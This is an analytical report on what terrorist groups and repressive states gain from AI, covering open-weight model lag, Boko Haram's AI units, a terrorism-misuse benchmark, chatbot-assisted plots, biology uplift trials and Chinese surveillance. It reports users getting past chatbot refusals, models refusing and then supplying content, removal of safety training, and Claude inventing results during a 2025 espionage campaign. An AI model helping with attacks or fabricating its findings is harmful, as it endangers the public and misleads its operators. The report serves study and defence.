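Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and estimates of how far it trails closed models vary. Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it six to seven months behind. Anthropic found a smaller difference in its own tests. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on the browser software in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has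 argued that releasing such models is risky. The test set-up also matters a great deal, since Mythos Preview succeeded in only 14% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, while the strongest models in the joint assessment succeeded on about half of the flaws.

Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a third set of tests, run by the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate exercise, the model had to find flaws the testers had planted in open-source code. Code it had memorised in training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular saw the same thing in closed models, so tests of this kind may overstate how skilled both kinds of model are.

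*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the newest measurement of the lag in general ability. It counts the days between the release of a model's weights and the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when the lag had grown to 93 days. Estimates depend on when the researcher makes them, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

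Raschka's figures do not show the lag narrowing steadily. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024, was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. The lag would have been almost twice as long if Chinese developers had published nothing, because Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, because the United States has tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and Western developers have made distillation harder. This forecast assumes that Chinese developers find no good substitute for rented chips or distillation. @IT reports that RedMonk found developers are taking longer to publish weights after they announce a model, increasingly for commercial reasons.

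Most of the measured lags are between two and seven months. The lag is usually longer for hacking than for general ability, and it may differ again for other skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of furniture assembly. A hacking result may not hold for biology, and AISI warns against generalizing from its tests in this way.

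AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Raschka points out that developers may have had equally good models in private for some time before release, which would give them a longer warning. A hospital has a few months to prepare if it learns of a new ability only when a company announces it.

### From access to use

An actor that has a model may still be unable to do much with it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz studied this problem in military history. His adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), holds that whether an actor adopts an innovation depends on financial intensity and organisational capital. Financial intensity is how much money the innovation takes, which is usually less if a civilian market already exists for it. Organisational capital is how well the actor can change the way it works. Horowitz expects organisations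 to change more easily if they define their task broadly, experiment a lot and are young, because old organisations accumulate people with reasons to block change.

Aircraft carriers required a great deal of money and organizational change, and few navies mastered them. Suicide bombing costs very little, but a group has to change how it recruits, trains and justifies itself. Many younger groups adopted it, often after learning from groups that already used it. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which had long-established methods, did not adopt it.

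AI has a huge civilian market, so cost is a small obstacle for anyone who only wants to use a model. The organisational obstacle varies with the task. One person can translate a leaflet with a chatbot. A secret police force that wants to search all its files with AI could download a model in an afternoon, but it may then need years to get rival departments to share their records, clerks to digitise decades of paper and officers to act on the results.

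Users also need to recognise when the model is wrong. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude overstated its findings and made up some results, so the operators had to check its work, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Moonshot warns in its release notes for Kimi K3 that the model may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous. A professional intelligence service can tolerate these faults, but a group without anyone who understands the task might not notice a mistake until the plan failed.

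The theory may underestimate how quickly AI spreads because a model, unlike a battleship, can write its own installation instructions and help a beginner correct errors. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that work that once took teams of experienced hackers can now run continuously for fairly unsophisticated users. They add that the attacks so far have exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software, so even a beginner's gains depend on how careless the victim is.

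Horowitz's two conditions suggest that armed groups can use a new model sooner than repressive states can. A repressive state would gain the most from connecting AI to its files, cameras and police, which takes money and reorganisation. An armed group has less to connect and reorganise, but it can use the model mostly for tasks that a few people can do with a computer.

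## What terrorist groups gain from AI

The most detailed account of an armed group using AI comes from north-east Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, held 57 interviews there with 27 former members of Boko Haram, and published the results in July 2026 as *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*. Boko Haram is a jihadist movement whose 17-year insurgency has killed more than 35,000 people. Its two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with Islamic State, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS). Former members of both factions described using AI for much of the practical work of fighting. Most analysts had thought jihadists were slow to take up AI and used it mainly for propaganda.

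### Boko Haram's AI units

ISWAP began using AI around 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, when Islamic State operatives came to its camps to teach it. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025, one attended by about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The trainers supplied laptops, helped set up accounts and answered questions afterwards. JAS got its training through different jihadist contacts. Juelich thinks that armed groups now share knowledge of AI through the same routes as knowledge of weapons and drones.

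Each faction then set up specialist units of 5 to 20 people behind the front line, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools. They passed questions up to a commander or a member of the unit, who consulted ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI or DeepSeek and sent back an answer. The units also managed the subscriptions and trained commanders. In Horowitz's theory of adoption, the hard part of using a cheap technology is changing the organisation. Boko Haram kept that change small, because commanders could send questions to specialists instead of learning to use AI well themselves.

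Former members said they used AI before, during and after attacks. They asked it for help identifying captured equipment, repairing weapons, improving explosives and planning raids, and used it to review failed attacks. When Nigerian forces dug trenches around their bases to stop assaults on motorcycles, ISWAP used AI to work out how riders could cross. One former fighter recalled an attack by 200 men in which 60 died, and said the group had learned with AI's help that 20 men were sometimes enough. A former member quoted in ADF Magazine said users could also speak their questions aloud. Even a fighter who read poorly could therefore have used a chatbot.

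Much of this is ordinary military knowledge that a regular army officer could get from a manual, an instructor or a mechanic. An insurgent group has fewer of these sources and often has to learn by experiment. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a former fighter whom Juelich interviewed: "Trial and error can kill you." AI could therefore help Boko Haram a good deal without giving it anything its enemies lack.

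It is unknown how much AI helped Boko Haram. Juelich says that her study, which relies on former members' memories, cannot determine whether AI measurably improved the group's operations, and she does not claim that any attack depended on it. Premium Times, a Nigerian news organisation that reviewed the 93-page report, notes in *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* that the report contains no forensic evidence or company records linking the group to the models. Defectors may exaggerate how advanced their old group was, or credit AI for improvements that came from experience or better materials. ASIS International treats the accounts as evidence that AI made the group more capable, but the interviews offer no comparison with what the group could have done without AI.

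The accounts are still hard to dismiss. The two factions are rivals and learned from different people, yet their former members described similar units and uses of AI. Juelich had also studied the conflict for almost ten years, as she says in Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*. Her interviews are good evidence that Boko Haram put people and money into AI, but much weaker evidence of what it gained.

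Press accounts disagree about when the interviews took place. Premium Times, working from the report, gives 2025 and 2026, while Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most in 2023 and 2024. When the AI was used matters more, and ASIS International says this was mainly in 2024. Developers have since replaced the models used then.

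Former members said that the models sometimes refused requests about explosives or attack plans, but that trained users usually got an answer anyway. AI companies told the *New York Times* in July 2026 that their safeguards had improved significantly, but Juelich did not test the newer ones. If the former members are right, the older safeguards failed against people with training, several accounts and plenty of time. A developer who tests a new model only against casual users would not discover such a weakness.

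Juelich also infers that other Islamic State affiliates have probably had similar training, because Islamic State runs its provinces as a connected network. She recommends research on those affiliates, on groups linked to al-Qaeda and on non-jihadist armed groups.

### How readily models help

Testing the models directly avoids the problem of memory. In *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism announced the first benchmark built specifically to test for terrorist misuse. It put nearly 2,500 requests based on real terrorist cases to 27 models and compared the answers with what someone could easily find by searching the web. About a third of the answers gave usable help beyond that.

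The models refused fully in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal and then supplied the content, so a tester who read only the first sentence would have counted these answers as safe. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives or acquiring firearms. Developers seem to have trained their models most heavily to refuse the requests they most expected.

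The user's stated purpose also made a large difference. Models complied with the same technical request between 17% and 42% of the time, depending on the reason given. A chatbot usually cannot check the reason, so safeguards that rely heavily on it are weak.

Two of the 27 were open-weight models from which somebody had removed the safety training. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. These two raise the overall average, but they do not account for it. DW, the German broadcaster, gives the overall share of usable answers as 32%. Suppose that every model received the same number of requests, and that every time a stripped model complied, the answer was usable. The other 25 models would still have given usable help about 27% of the time:

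(27 × 32% − 89% − 100%) ÷ 25 ≈ 27%

Most of these were open-weight models, so the 27% figure does not measure how likely a leading chatbot is to help a customer. Tech Against Terrorism also gave each model a safety score out of 100. Among the closed models, Claude got 98, Gemini 90, ChatGPT 86 and Grok 83, according to LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert*. The testers used a more advanced, paid version of Claude and the lightest consumer settings for the others, so the comparison was not quite fair. Closed models did not always do better than open ones. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, was one of the two safest models, along with Claude.

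A good safety score for an open-weight model applies only to the version its developer released, because users can remove the safety training from a copy with free tools.

Each request in the benchmark was a single message in English, and the requests covered 26 of the 151 types of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism has identified. The organisation calls its results a conservative floor, because a real user could ask a follow-up question or try again after a refusal. That is a reasonable claim about what the models will write, but the danger could still be smaller than the results suggest, because nobody tried to carry out the instructions. An answer can contain more than a web search would find and still be wrong, or be useless to somebody who lacks the materials or loses their nerve. The benchmark also did not test whether weeks of conversation would strengthen someone's intention to attack.

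### Plots in Europe and North America

Police and court records come closer to showing what attackers do with chatbots' answers. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, by Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova, examines twelve violent plots in which the suspects had used AI chatbots. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, published the analysis in October 2026. It leaves out propaganda and looks only at whether AI had a part in preparing violence. It counts at least eleven such plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. It begins with a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack, possibly with the help of AI.

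Documented use of a chatbot is clearly still the exception, with only twelve cases in ICCT's figures. European Union countries alone reported 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, including those that failed or that police foiled, and arrested 486 people on suspicion of terrorist links, according to The Korea Times' *EU warns of chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (2026). Six people died in the attacks. ICCT's figures cover a longer period and a second continent, so the two sets of numbers can't be used to calculate a rate of chatbot use.

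The true number of plots involving AI is probably higher than the reported number, because police do not always disclose what they find on a suspect's phone and details often stay secret until a trial. But a suspect's use of a chatbot does not prove that the chatbot made a difference to the plot. As more people use chatbots for everyday questions, investigators will find them on more suspects' phones. This may explain some of the increase that Small Wars Journal reports for 2025, citing research by Broekaert and Webber.

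A bombing in Delhi in November 2025 shows how hard it is to separate AI's contribution from that of other sources. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* cites a May 2026 charge sheet in which investigators allege that the main suspect used both YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a weapon. The charge sheet, as CSIS describes it, does not establish whether he could have learned enough from the videos alone. If he could have, ChatGPT may only have saved him time, but it may have mattered a great deal if he needed answers to his questions to make sense of them.

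Tech Against Terrorism keeps a broader list of more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. It links them to more than 70 deaths in attacks where somebody had used AI, though some or all of the victims might have died without it.

Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, expects AI to matter more to lone attackers than to organised groups, though he thinks the gains "may be incremental rather than dramatic", Computer Weekly reports. A chatbot could replace a human contact who explains complicated instructions. That would be especially useful to teenagers, who know few people with relevant experience. About a third of the terrorism suspects arrested in the EU in 2025 were under 18. Boko Haram's experience suggests Hall may underestimate AI's value to organised groups. They have more uses for it than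 a lone attacker, and once one member learns to use it well, the others can benefit.

### Cheaper tactics or new ones

In their CSIS brief, Byman and Subrahmanian accept that terrorists will use AI but doubt that it will transform terrorism. They argue that terrorist groups are usually conservative about technology because failure is so damaging. A new kind of bomb that does not explode wastes scarce money and may lead the police to its makers. Testing it beforehand increases the risk of discovery. Guns and several common types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and a group with a dependable method has little reason to replace it.

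Terrorists adopt tools that other people have already made cheap and reliable. At its height, Islamic State used commercial social media platforms better than most governments did. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to follow this pattern, with the largest effects in propaganda, recruitment and support work. A group that once needed translators and video editors can now publish in many languages with a small staff. Islamic State's branch in Khorasan used AI to make news bulletins after the attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall in March 2024. AI also makes forged documents, fake charities and fraudulent messages more convincing, which matters because many groups need money more urgently than better weapons.

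AI makes propaganda easier to produce, but most people who see extremist material reject it. Social media companies also have far more staff and technical skill for finding it than terrorists have for hiding it. Byman and Subrahmanian are more worried about companion chatbots. In the past, a lonely person usually joined a violent movement through friends, relatives or a recruiter. A chatbot could partly fill that role by validating a grievance for months and steering the person towards extremist material.

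Byman and Subrahmanian expect a smaller change in the attacks themselves, with a modest increase in the competence of the least skilled attackers and no great increase in sophisticated attacks. Untrained people often fail because they panic, make careless mistakes or can't organise the logistics, and advice does little to prevent these failures. Large operations need money, secrecy and people who trust each other.

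Other specialists reach similar conclusions. Graig Klein of Leiden University, commenting on Juelich's findings in Modern Ghana, calls AI a "force multiplier" that improves what groups can already do and is less likely to lead to new kinds of attack. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argue in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026) that AI offers terrorists efficiency and that many of the predicted dangers come from imagining the worst case. But they expect AI to make researching targets much easier than an ordinary search engine does.

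In an essay for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Broekaert and Clarke draw on the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's work on which technologies violent extremists choose. Extremists usually choose technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to carry and hide, and on sale to the public, and that work well with other new technologies. The man who attacked New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, for example, used smart glasses to examine the area beforehand. Chatbots fit this description as well as smart glasses do, so the theory predicts that terrorists will use AI, though not how much more harm they will do with it.

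Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, accepts nearly all of the sceptics' reasoning about how terrorists choose technology but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to get, an open-weight model without safeguards suits them almost perfectly, because it has many uses and no company can see what they do with it. He also thinks someone drifting towards violence may get a little help at a time, first in fixing an error in a plan and later in overcoming a doubt about going through with it. Because these small effects add up, he considers it a mistake to look for a single answer that turns a harmless person into a capable one.

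In this argument, Hadley explains why terrorists might adopt a model stripped of its safety training, but not what new kind of attack they could carry out with it. Stripping a model can make its answers worse, and a group in hiding may have nowhere to run the largest models. Boko Haram's units also seem to have got much of what they wanted from ordinary commercial chatbots. If companies improved the safeguards on their closed models, stripped models would become more attractive to such groups, and some users could switch to them, where nobody can monitor their use.

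The evidence so far supports sceptics who doubt that AI will lead terrorist groups to new kinds of attack. ISWAP still attacks army bases on motorcycles, and Boko Haram still uses bombs and drones. But more efficient versions of these methods can kill more people. About half of the EU's terrorist attacks in 2025 failed or were stopped by the authorities, so attackers could succeed more often without inventing new methods. Similarly, an insurgency like Boko Haram, which attacks week after week, can carry out more raids if it loses fewer men in each one.

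Help from a government could change this assessment, because a sponsor can supply the engineers and equipment that armed groups lack. Byman and Subrahmanian point to Iran, which has capable intelligence services and close ties to militias across the Middle East. They expect such sponsors to be careful and to help their allies mainly with hacking, propaganda and selected operations. A government that supports attacks in secret wants to control how far they go, and may not want a militia to develop abilities it did not foresee.

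### Mass-casualty weapons

Gradual improvement is less reassuring when one successful attack could kill thousands. Some of Juelich's interviewees said they were open to using weapons that could do this, although they described only conventional uses of AI. GNET, a network that studies extremism and technology, has published a warning like Amodei's that AI could give would-be mass killers the skill they lack.

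Lack of knowledge is only one obstacle to a catastrophic attack. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes that even groups that want to carry one out face material and organisational problems. Byman and Subrahmanian add that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words. They worry most about cults and nihilists, who have no supporters to lose but often have few resources. In one recent case of violence without a clear ideology, a 16-year-old in Finland stabbed three fellow pupils.

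Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, had the motive and the resources to pursue biological weapons. It was rich and had many scientists and engineers among its members. It spent years trying to make these weapons, but its attempts to use them are not known to have killed anyone. Byman and Subrahmanian credit it with limited success in turning biological agents into weapons.

Aum's failure is evidence that money, educated members and published science are not enough. If the cult failed mainly because of secrecy, haste and poor organisation, a chatbot would have helped little. But if its scientists made technical mistakes that an experienced colleague would have noticed, a good model might have helped them find those mistakes. Both kinds of problem probably contributed, so the case does not show that a similar group would fail today.

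In a laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet. Both groups attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. That is about four people compared with five, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

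The researchers also estimated that, on a typical single task, novices with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubling it.

This uncertainty matters more when a project has many steps. In a hypothetical project with five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, a novice would complete all five about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If AI made success on each step 1.4 times as likely, or 70%, the novice would complete the project about 17% of the time. If AI made success on each step only 0.74 times as likely, or 37%, that figure would fall to 0.7%. Hong and colleagues did not observe a large gain in completed sequences, but only about nine people finished in total, so they could not rule one out.

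The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are considerably stronger. Byman and Subrahmanian cite recent assessments in which advanced models increasingly outperformed trained experts at narrow tasks, including troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Those results don't show that newer models would help beginners in the laboratory, because Hong and colleagues found that models that did well on written biology tests gave beginners little measurable help there. Only another laboratory trial could show whether newer models do better, and no comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

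The participants in the trial were also novices, whereas the most likely attackers are groups like Aum, which would start with trained scientists. Those scientists might gain less from AI because they already know more, or they might gain more because they can recognise a useful answer. Boko Haram's training sessions suggest that people can also learn to get better results from the same model. In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt, because the researchers provided a laboratory and nobody had to hide from the police. Participants who completed the tasks would still have been far from having a weapon, let alone using one successfully.

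AI developers publish their own assessments of this danger. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex treats that model as "High" capability in biology, the level at which OpenAI thinks a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat.

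OpenAI's rating concerns beginners and known threats, while Anthropic's threshold concerns weapons that do not yet exist. Neither company has shown in a laboratory that its model would enable an attack, and OpenAI applies its rating partly as a precaution. Anthropic's warning is more worrying in the case of a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which already had money and scientists. Very few terrorist groups have either, and most of the actors with enough resources to fit Anthropic's description are governments.

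## What repressive states gain from AI

A ruler who wants to silence opponents needs informers to report what people say, censors to read what they write, police to arrest them and soldiers to control crowds. The ruler has to pay these people, and any of them can warn a friend, take a bribe, leak a file or refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a ruler's dependence on them spreads some of the power through society.

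AI can do part of the work of repression. A policeman watching a screen may recognise his cousin among the protesters and say nothing, but face-recognition software will flag the cousin like anyone else. Informing and censorship are much easier to automate than arrests, because they consist mostly of watching and reading, while arrests still have to be made in person.

| Job | What AI can do now | What still takes people |
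|---|---|---|
| Informers | Match faces, follow phones, read messages | Hearing what people say in private |
| Censors | Flag and delete banned posts within seconds | Judging new jokes and allusions |
| Police | Find a person, raise an alarm about a crowd | Checking the match, making the arrest |
| Prosecutors and judges | Compile evidence, recommend a sentence | Taking the decision |
| Soldiers | Help find targets, guide some drones | Holding a street or a town |

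### From a camera to an arrest

In 2020 the newspaper of China's Ministry of Public Security described an arrest in Hangzhou. Police software matched a man on the street to a known fugitive and alerted officers, who arrested him within 17 minutes. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, recounts the case. The Human Rights Foundation paid for the study. A police newspaper will naturally pick a success, but the case illustrates the usual sequence of match, alert and arrest.

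Software finds each face in street camera footage, turns it into a list of numbers and compares that list with those of faces in a database. If two lists are close enough, the software sends an alert. Officers have to check the alerts because even good software makes mistakes at this scale. If it wrongly matched one passer-by in 1,000, a station with 100,000 passengers a day would produce about 100 false alarms.

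The alert also has to reach the right officer in time, which can be harder than taking the picture. Pudong, a district of Shanghai, has tried to solve this with a system it calls City Brain. Neighbourhood and town platforms pass data to a district centre, which had at least 290,000 cameras connected to it by 2021. Much of the work is harmless, such as tracking rubbish collection. But in 2023 Zhangjiang, a town in Pudong, ordered software for about 2,300 video feeds to spot badly parked cars and raise an alarm when a crowd gathered. The order did not specify which crowds, and the same function could prevent a crush at a concert or alert police to the first 50 people at a protest.

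Police also want to act before anything happens. An earlier Shanghai system, the Public Security Brain, had more than 700,000 sensors and detectors, and its stated aim was to prevent crime. Predictive software finds patterns in past cases, so its results depend on whom the police watched before. If police record prayer as a warning sign, software trained on their records will flag later prayers as well. Some Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, have had to install phone apps that alert police to Arabic script or verses of the Quran, according to Lawfare, a site on law and security.

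States can sometimes deter protesters without arresting them. Ryan and colleagues report that during the 2022 protests against China's Covid lockdowns, the authorities traced even people who had covered their faces and had no contact with the police. Officers visited them at home and warned them never to protest again. Home visits take far less manpower than mass arrests, and they show protesters that covering their faces did not prevent the police from finding them.

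AI may also play a part in the trial and imprisonment of people whom police arrest. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court told all Chinese courts to develop an AI system by 2025, though it said that AI would never make rulings. A system in Shanghai compiles evidence for prosecutors and can recommend a sentence, but defence lawyers cannot examine its model. A prison in Guangzhou introduced a face-recognition roll call that also flagged inmates who seemed angry.

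### What language models add

China was already using face recognition widely before ChatGPT existed. Face recognition can identify a person, but much of what police know is written down in witness statements, hotel registers and chat logs. A language model can summarise these records and answer questions about them in ordinary words. An officer could ask which guests at a certain hotel had also signed a petition, without knowing how to search either set of records.

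Many Chinese police forces announced uses of AI in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model. Hangzhou added R1 to its city-management system, City Brain. Police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, said their system could analyse suspects' movements and the features of vehicles to help them decide where to send officers. The prison administration of Fujian province said it was using DeepSeek to connect prisoners' personal traits, communications and family backgrounds and make predictions from them.

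These officials have a reason to sound modern, and Ryan and colleagues warn that both agencies and their suppliers may exaggerate. They think generative AI in the city systems is at a fairly early stage and probably helps most with sorting large amounts of data.

Automation has gone further in censorship. AI systems now scan huge numbers of posts and delete banned material within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell their censorship systems to smaller companies, which must censor under Chinese law. But models may fail to flag a new joke about a leader until somebody explains it. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for online censors and found that companies still wanted people for their cultural and political judgement.

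Repressive states can also censor the answers chatbots give. A 2025 Chinese national standard requires developers to exclude any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal or undesirable", and to test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk. In an interview with CIVICUS, *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), Ryan says that readers may notice the gap left by a deleted post, but a chatbot that gives the approved version of events leaves no gap to notice.

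Language models may increase surveillance most for people whose languages few police officers speak. Until now, monitoring a call in Uyghur has required a Uyghur speaker, who might have sympathised with the caller. Most commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly because such small markets offer little profit. The Chinese state is therefore backing models for these languages, and for Mongolian and Korean, with the stated purpose of monitoring text, audio and video.

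OpenAI's October 2025 threat report described a user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, who asked ChatGPT for help with a proposal for a warning system. The system would compare transport bookings with police records to detect travel by Uyghurs and other people whom the user called high-risk. OpenAI banned the account but could not see whether anyone built the system.

### Police purchases and later protest

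Officials' announcements cannot establish whether these uses of AI reduce protest. The best evidence comes from the economics paper *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which combined news records of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost 3 million government contracts. The database included 28,023 contracts between public-security agencies and companies that make face-recognition AI. One police department in Heilongjiang province had ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

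They first asked whether unrest leads police to buy AI. They compared each prefecture, a unit of government below the province, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (roughly the usual size of the differences in the data), purchases of police AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so police seem to have been reacting to it.

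Something else, such as a fast-growing local economy, could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues used local weather to predict unrest. When protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder affect whether people in a particular prefecture also protest, but they don't directly affect whether the police there buy software. Unrest predicted this way also led to more purchases, with a larger effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, which is strong evidence that unrest causes the purchases.

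It is harder to establish whether the purchases then reduce unrest. Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather again, testing whether conditions that favour protest had less effect in prefectures that already had more police AI. In prefectures with an average amount of police AI, each standard deviation increase in the weather measure raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where police AI was one standard deviation above average, the increase was about 0.69, or a quarter less. Where police had bought a lot of both AI and cameras, the weather's effect was smaller by at least half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect.

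The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. With all the controls included, the 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 2% to one of about 54%. Police AI, unlike the weather, is not randomly distributed, and a prefecture that buys a lot of it may also have a tougher police chief or better informers. Beraja and colleagues checked several such explanations, including past unrest, police hiring and the career hopes of local leaders, and none accounted for the result. They also relied on news reports, so fewer reported protests could mean more censorship, although they argue that the authorities generally do not censor news of local unrest. The study therefore offers stronger evidence that police buy AI because of protests than that the AI prevents later protests.

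It also contains the most direct evidence that AI replaces people. In the year after a police department bought AI, it hired significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. The department needed fewer police on the street and more who could work with the software's output.

The companies gained too. A company whose first government contract came from the police in a prefecture with recent unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6%. Some were for commercial customers. Its chance of starting to export roughly tripled. Police contracts give a company money and access to data, such as street video, which it can use to train other products. Repression can therefore help companies improve their technology, which makes repression easier. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main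 reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its innovation.

### Who buys surveillance AI

Many of these products end up abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) counts 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the seller in 250 of them and the United States in 215. The paper divides the buyers into mature democracies and a second group of autocracies and weak democracies.

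Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies made an average of 18.2 deals each to import surveillance AI, and the other countries averaged 8.5. Mature democracies are richer and buy more technology of most kinds, so Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with other advanced goods, such as robots, adjusting for income and distance. For those other goods, a trade link was 3.8 percentage points less likely if the buyer was an autocracy or weak democracy. For surveillance AI, the difference was about half a point. Less democratic countries buy surveillance AI about as readily as comparable democracies do, although they are less likely to buy other advanced goods.

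After the same adjustments, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. China's other advanced exports were not more likely to go to these countries, and neither were American exports of surveillance AI. American companies also sold surveillance AI to these countries, but they made fewer deals, 0.8 per country compared with China's 2.2.

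Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. Purchases had not been rising beforehand, and the same countries did not buy more of other advanced goods, which suggests that the unrest caused the increase. Election quality tended to fall at the same time, but this is much weaker evidence that the technology caused the decline. A president who has decided to rig an election may buy cameras, jail candidates and close newspapers in the same year, and the election would be unfair even without the cameras.

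The data cover deals that companies or the press made public, and include prices for only about 5% of them. They also end in 2021, before police could buy systems built around modern language models.

Democracies use surveillance AI too. The economists started from *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, a 2019 Carnegie Endowment report in which the political scientist Steven Feldstein documented the technology in 75 countries. He found it in a larger share of advanced democracies than of closed autocracies. Lawfare notes that tools like those used on the Uyghurs have become increasingly popular with local police in the United States. But wrongly identified Uyghurs, unlike Americans, have little hope of suing or going to a newspaper.

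Buying an AI system does not guarantee results, as Horowitz's theory of adoption would predict. Ryan and colleagues write that combining data across departments and regions is at least as complex as collecting it, even in China, which has worked on the problem for decades. A poorer government may have identity records full of duplicates, cameras that nobody repairs and police who take an hour to reach the scene. Bad data will not necessarily protect the public, though, because police who do not care whom they arrest can act on a false match as easily as on a true one.

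### Hacking and war abroad

In espionage, AI mainly lets a state do more with the same staff. The best-documented case is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a Chinese campaign that used Claude in 2025. Its roughly 30 targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It explored networks, found and exploited weaknesses, collected passwords, sorted the stolen data and wrote up what it had done. People stepped in at a few decision points.

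If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten campaigns in the time one used to take. The real gain was probably smaller, because the operators had to check for invented results. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source software, but the number of attacks and the way the group coordinated them were new.

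In March 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public model completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack on a company as the best one 18 months earlier, and that a full attempt cost about £65. It also found that such attacks tend to be fairly easy to detect. This is a serious problem for spies who want to stay in a ministry's network for years, but less of one for a security service that wants to copy an exiled journalist's contacts once, since the journalist may have nobody watching the network.

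Google's security researchers reported in January 2025 that Iranian state-backed hackers were the heaviest users of its Gemini model among the groups they tracked. The hackers used it to research defence organisations, look into software flaws and write material for their campaigns. Google found that the model made state-backed hackers more productive but had not yet given them new abilities. Like Anthropic, Google can report only what happens on its own service.

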